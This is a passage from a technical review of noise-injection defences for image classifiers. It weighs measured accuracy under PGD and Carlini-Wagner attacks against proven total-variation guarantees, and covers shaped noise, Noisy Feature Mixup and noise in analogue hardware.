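|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.873 | 0.456 | 0.468 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.32$ | 0.876 | 0.566 | 0.512 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.824 | 0.587 | 0.489 |

On these figures, noise of 0.32 matches adversarial training on clean images and does better under both attacks. But several details suggest that the attacks were too weak to support this ranking:

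- The network without any noise or other defence kept an accuracy of 0.384 under PGD. Ordinary networks usually lose nearly all their accuracy to an attack of this size.
- At $\sigma=0.32$, going from 10 to 20 PGD steps lowered accuracy from 0.720 to 0.566, so further steps might have lowered it more.
- On CIFAR-100 with $\sigma=0.05$, accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack rose from 0.357 to 0.410 when the attack went from 20 to 60 steps. A working search should not get worse with more time.

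The Carlini and Wagner attack also has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image. With enough freedom, an attacker can fool any useful classifier, so the accuracy that remains under attack mostly measures how often the search failed and does not correspond to any certified radius. Pinot and colleagues caution that averaging over many more than 80 draws would weaken their results.

The ranking did not hold on ImageNet under PGD. A network with noise of 0.1 had an accuracy of 0.625 on clean images and 0.061 under PGD, while an adversarially trained network had 0.739 and 0.239. The noisy network was more accurate under the Carlini and Wagner attack, with 0.301 compared with 0.100.

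### The gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy

Accuracy under the PGD attack was far higher than the proofs guarantee. Changing each of 3,072 pixel values by 0.06 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 3.3, or 6.7 times the noise level at $\sigma=0.5$. At that ratio, even the tighter of the two risk bounds guarantees an accuracy of practically zero, but the measured accuracy was 0.587. Däubener and Fischer's network with input noise shows a similar gap. For an attack of size 1.5, the proof guarantees a single-draw accuracy of about 0.01%, and they measured 40.6%.

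Part of this gap is probably real robustness. The guarantee has to hold for every possible network with the same noise and clean accuracy, including one whose decision boundary is a flat surface placed exactly where the attack does the most damage. A trained network is unlikely to be that vulnerable on every image. The rest of the gap comes from attacks that failed to find a harmful change that exists. The experiments do not measure the two parts separately, so accuracy above the guaranteed level is not certified. For the network with $\sigma=0.5$, the results establish only that the worst-case accuracy under changes of up to 0.06 per pixel value is between about 0 and 0.587.

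The experiments agree with the theory about the effect of noise. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.954 to 0.824 and raised accuracy under PGD from 0.408 to 0.587. No measured accuracy falls below a proved bound, although this is a weak test when the bound is close to zero.

A more informative experiment would attack the same network with $\ell_2$ changes of size 0.5, where the guaranteed accuracy is 0.47. A measured accuracy near 0.47 would show that the bound is nearly exact for that network, while one clearly below that would point to a mistake in the noise or the code.

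### Noise after the first layer

Pinot and colleagues also trained networks with noise in the first activation layer instead of on the image. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only slowly as the Gaussian noise increased:

| $\sigma$ in the first activation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.956 |
| 0.45 | 0.935 |
| 1.00 | 0.916 |
| 1.55 | 0.900 |
| 2.00 | 0.886 |

Noise of 2.00 in the first activation reduces accuracy less than noise of 0.32 on the image, which gives an accuracy of 0.876. The guarantee depends on $\sigma/L$, and the paper does not report the Lipschitz constant $L$ for these networks, so this comparison does not show that the network tolerates six times as much useful noise.

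Using the TV bound, noise of 2.00 would guarantee an accuracy of about 0.79 against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.5 if $L$ were 1, but only about 0.10 if $L$ were 10. At $L=6.25$, this noise would give the same $\varepsilon$ as noise of 0.32 on the image. Values of $L$ this large are plausible, because training tends to raise $L$ when nothing prevents it.

Adding noise to the first activation showed no large advantage over adding it to the image in measured resistance to attack. With noise of 1.55 in the first activation, the network had a clean accuracy of 0.900 and an accuracy of 0.526 under 20-step PGD. Noise of 0.20 and 0.32 on the image gave clean accuracies of 0.913 and 0.876, and accuracies of 0.539 and 0.566 under the same attack. The network with hidden-layer noise did slightly worse under PGD than both image-noise networks, although its clean accuracy was between theirs.

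### Noise shaped to match the attack

All the noise so far has had the same variance in every direction. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) tests noise with more variance in the directions in which attacks move the features. The study measured how the activations of a small convolutional network changed when an attack altered the training images. It then added Gaussian noise to the second convolutional layer, with the same covariance as those changes, and retrained the later layers on unaltered images. The covariance was not learned through gradient training.

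The comparison held the average variance per feature fixed at 2.0. The table gives accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at attack strength 0.16, averaged over ten networks.

| Attack | Full covariance | Separate variance for each feature | Equal variance | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Square | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Square is a random search that uses no gradients. The study's text gives 0.55 for AutoPGD at strength 0.166. This conflicts with the table and matches the result the study reports elsewhere for strength 0.10.

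The Gaussian formula suggests why the shape of the noise matters. With covariance $\Sigma$, the TV distance depends on the size of the feature shift in the norm $\|\cdot\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. Suppose an attack can shift the features anywhere within an ellipse that extends 2 along one axis and 0.5 along the other. With variance 1 on both axes, the largest TV distance is 0.68. Giving the first axis 16 times the variance of the second, with the same total variance, reduces it to 0.53. Equal variance is best when an attack can move the features equally far in every direction, but the layers before the noise usually stretch some directions more than others.

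The best type of noise depended on the layer where it was added. Against AutoPGD at strength 0.10, noise in the first layer gave an accuracy of 0.56 with separate variances, 0.50 with equal variance and 0.49 with full covariance. In the second layer, full covariance was best at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for equal variance. Against gradient attacks, a covariance measured from the network's responses to images with random Gaussian noise worked about as well as one measured from the attack used in the test.

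Adversarial training still did better, with an accuracy of 0.74 against PGD at strength 0.1, compared with 0.57 for noise with full covariance. Ordinary Gaussian noise on the input also generally protected better than shaped noise against weak and moderate attacks.

The study does not mention averaging the attacks over the noise, so a stronger attack might reduce the 0.33. A search without gradients often beats gradient attacks when noise merely hides the gradient, but it did not do so here. Still, the study bounds neither the Lipschitz constant nor the TV distance, so its results are measurements under chosen attacks and carry no guarantee.

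### Training with noise and predicting without it

The main experiments in Noisy Feature Mixup, whose TV theorem contains errors, test deterministic networks trained on mixed and noisy features. Compared with ordinary training, this method raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.6% to 95.4% on clean test images, from 56.3% to 83.0% on images with added white noise of standard deviation 0.3, and from 55.2% to 73.3% on images with 10% of pixels set to black or white.

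Experiments on CIFAR-100 separate the effects of mixing and noise. Under the strongest white noise tested, a network trained with neither was 23.5% accurate. Mixing alone gave 23.8%, noise alone 46.6%, and the combination 55.3%. On clean images, mixing helped more, raising accuracy from 76.9% to 79.7%, while noise alone raised it to 78.1%.

The networks also resisted a seven-step PGD attack better than ordinary networks did, but less well than adversarially trained ones. The random-noise and PGD tests could still have missed a harmful change, and the TV bounds do not cover these deterministic networks.

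### Noise from analogue hardware

Analogue chips, which represent numbers as electrical currents or light, can run neural networks on less energy than digital chips, but their calculations are noisy. Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, simulated such chips by adding Gaussian noise to the activations, multiplying the activations by Gaussian noise, or both. They measured how much noise a network tolerates before its accuracy falls halfway to chance. They did not test adversarial attacks.

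For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with noise in every layer, the halfway point was 1.95 for additive noise and 0.63 for multiplicative noise. The first number is an absolute amount and the second is relative to each activation, so the higher value for additive noise does not show that it is less harmful.

The networks compensated for additive noise by making the signal larger. Borras and colleagues compared ordinary networks with ones whose weights were restricted to between −1 and 1. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, the average weights in the noisy layers grew to between 13 and 51 times the size of the restricted ones. Larger weights improve tolerance of random noise but can make a TV certificate useless by raising $L$. Lecuyer and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the sensitivity of the early layers constant.

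Multiplicative noise produced a different adaptation. When Borras and colleagues injected it at one layer at a time, some layers tolerated a standard deviation of $10^{10}$ while accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points. The networks had learned to represent information by whether an activation was close to zero or very large. To check this, Borras and colleagues replaced the activations in each cluster with a single value, and accuracy hardly changed. The adaptation did not work when every layer was noisy, because the last layers have to decode the two-valued signal.

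This coding makes a network robust to multiplicative noise because the noise leaves exact zeros unchanged. Such noise gives a poor certificate for the same reason.

The order of the two kinds of noise affected accuracy. Networks could still learn the two-valued code if the multiplicative noise came first, even when the additive noise after it was up to ten times as large. If the additive noise came first, strong multiplicative noise amplified it, and accuracy fell much further.

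Running a layer several times and averaging the results can reduce the effect of hardware noise. Borras and colleagues gave more runs to the layers that were most sensitive to noise, with the same total number of runs as two per layer. Without batch normalisation, this raised the accuracy of a small network on handwritten digits from 68.2% to 87.1%, and of LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 62.4%. But averaging also weakens any TV guarantee that relies on the hardware's noise. Averaging four runs halves the noise's standard deviation, so a layer with $\varepsilon=0.20$ for a given attack would have $\varepsilon=0.39$.
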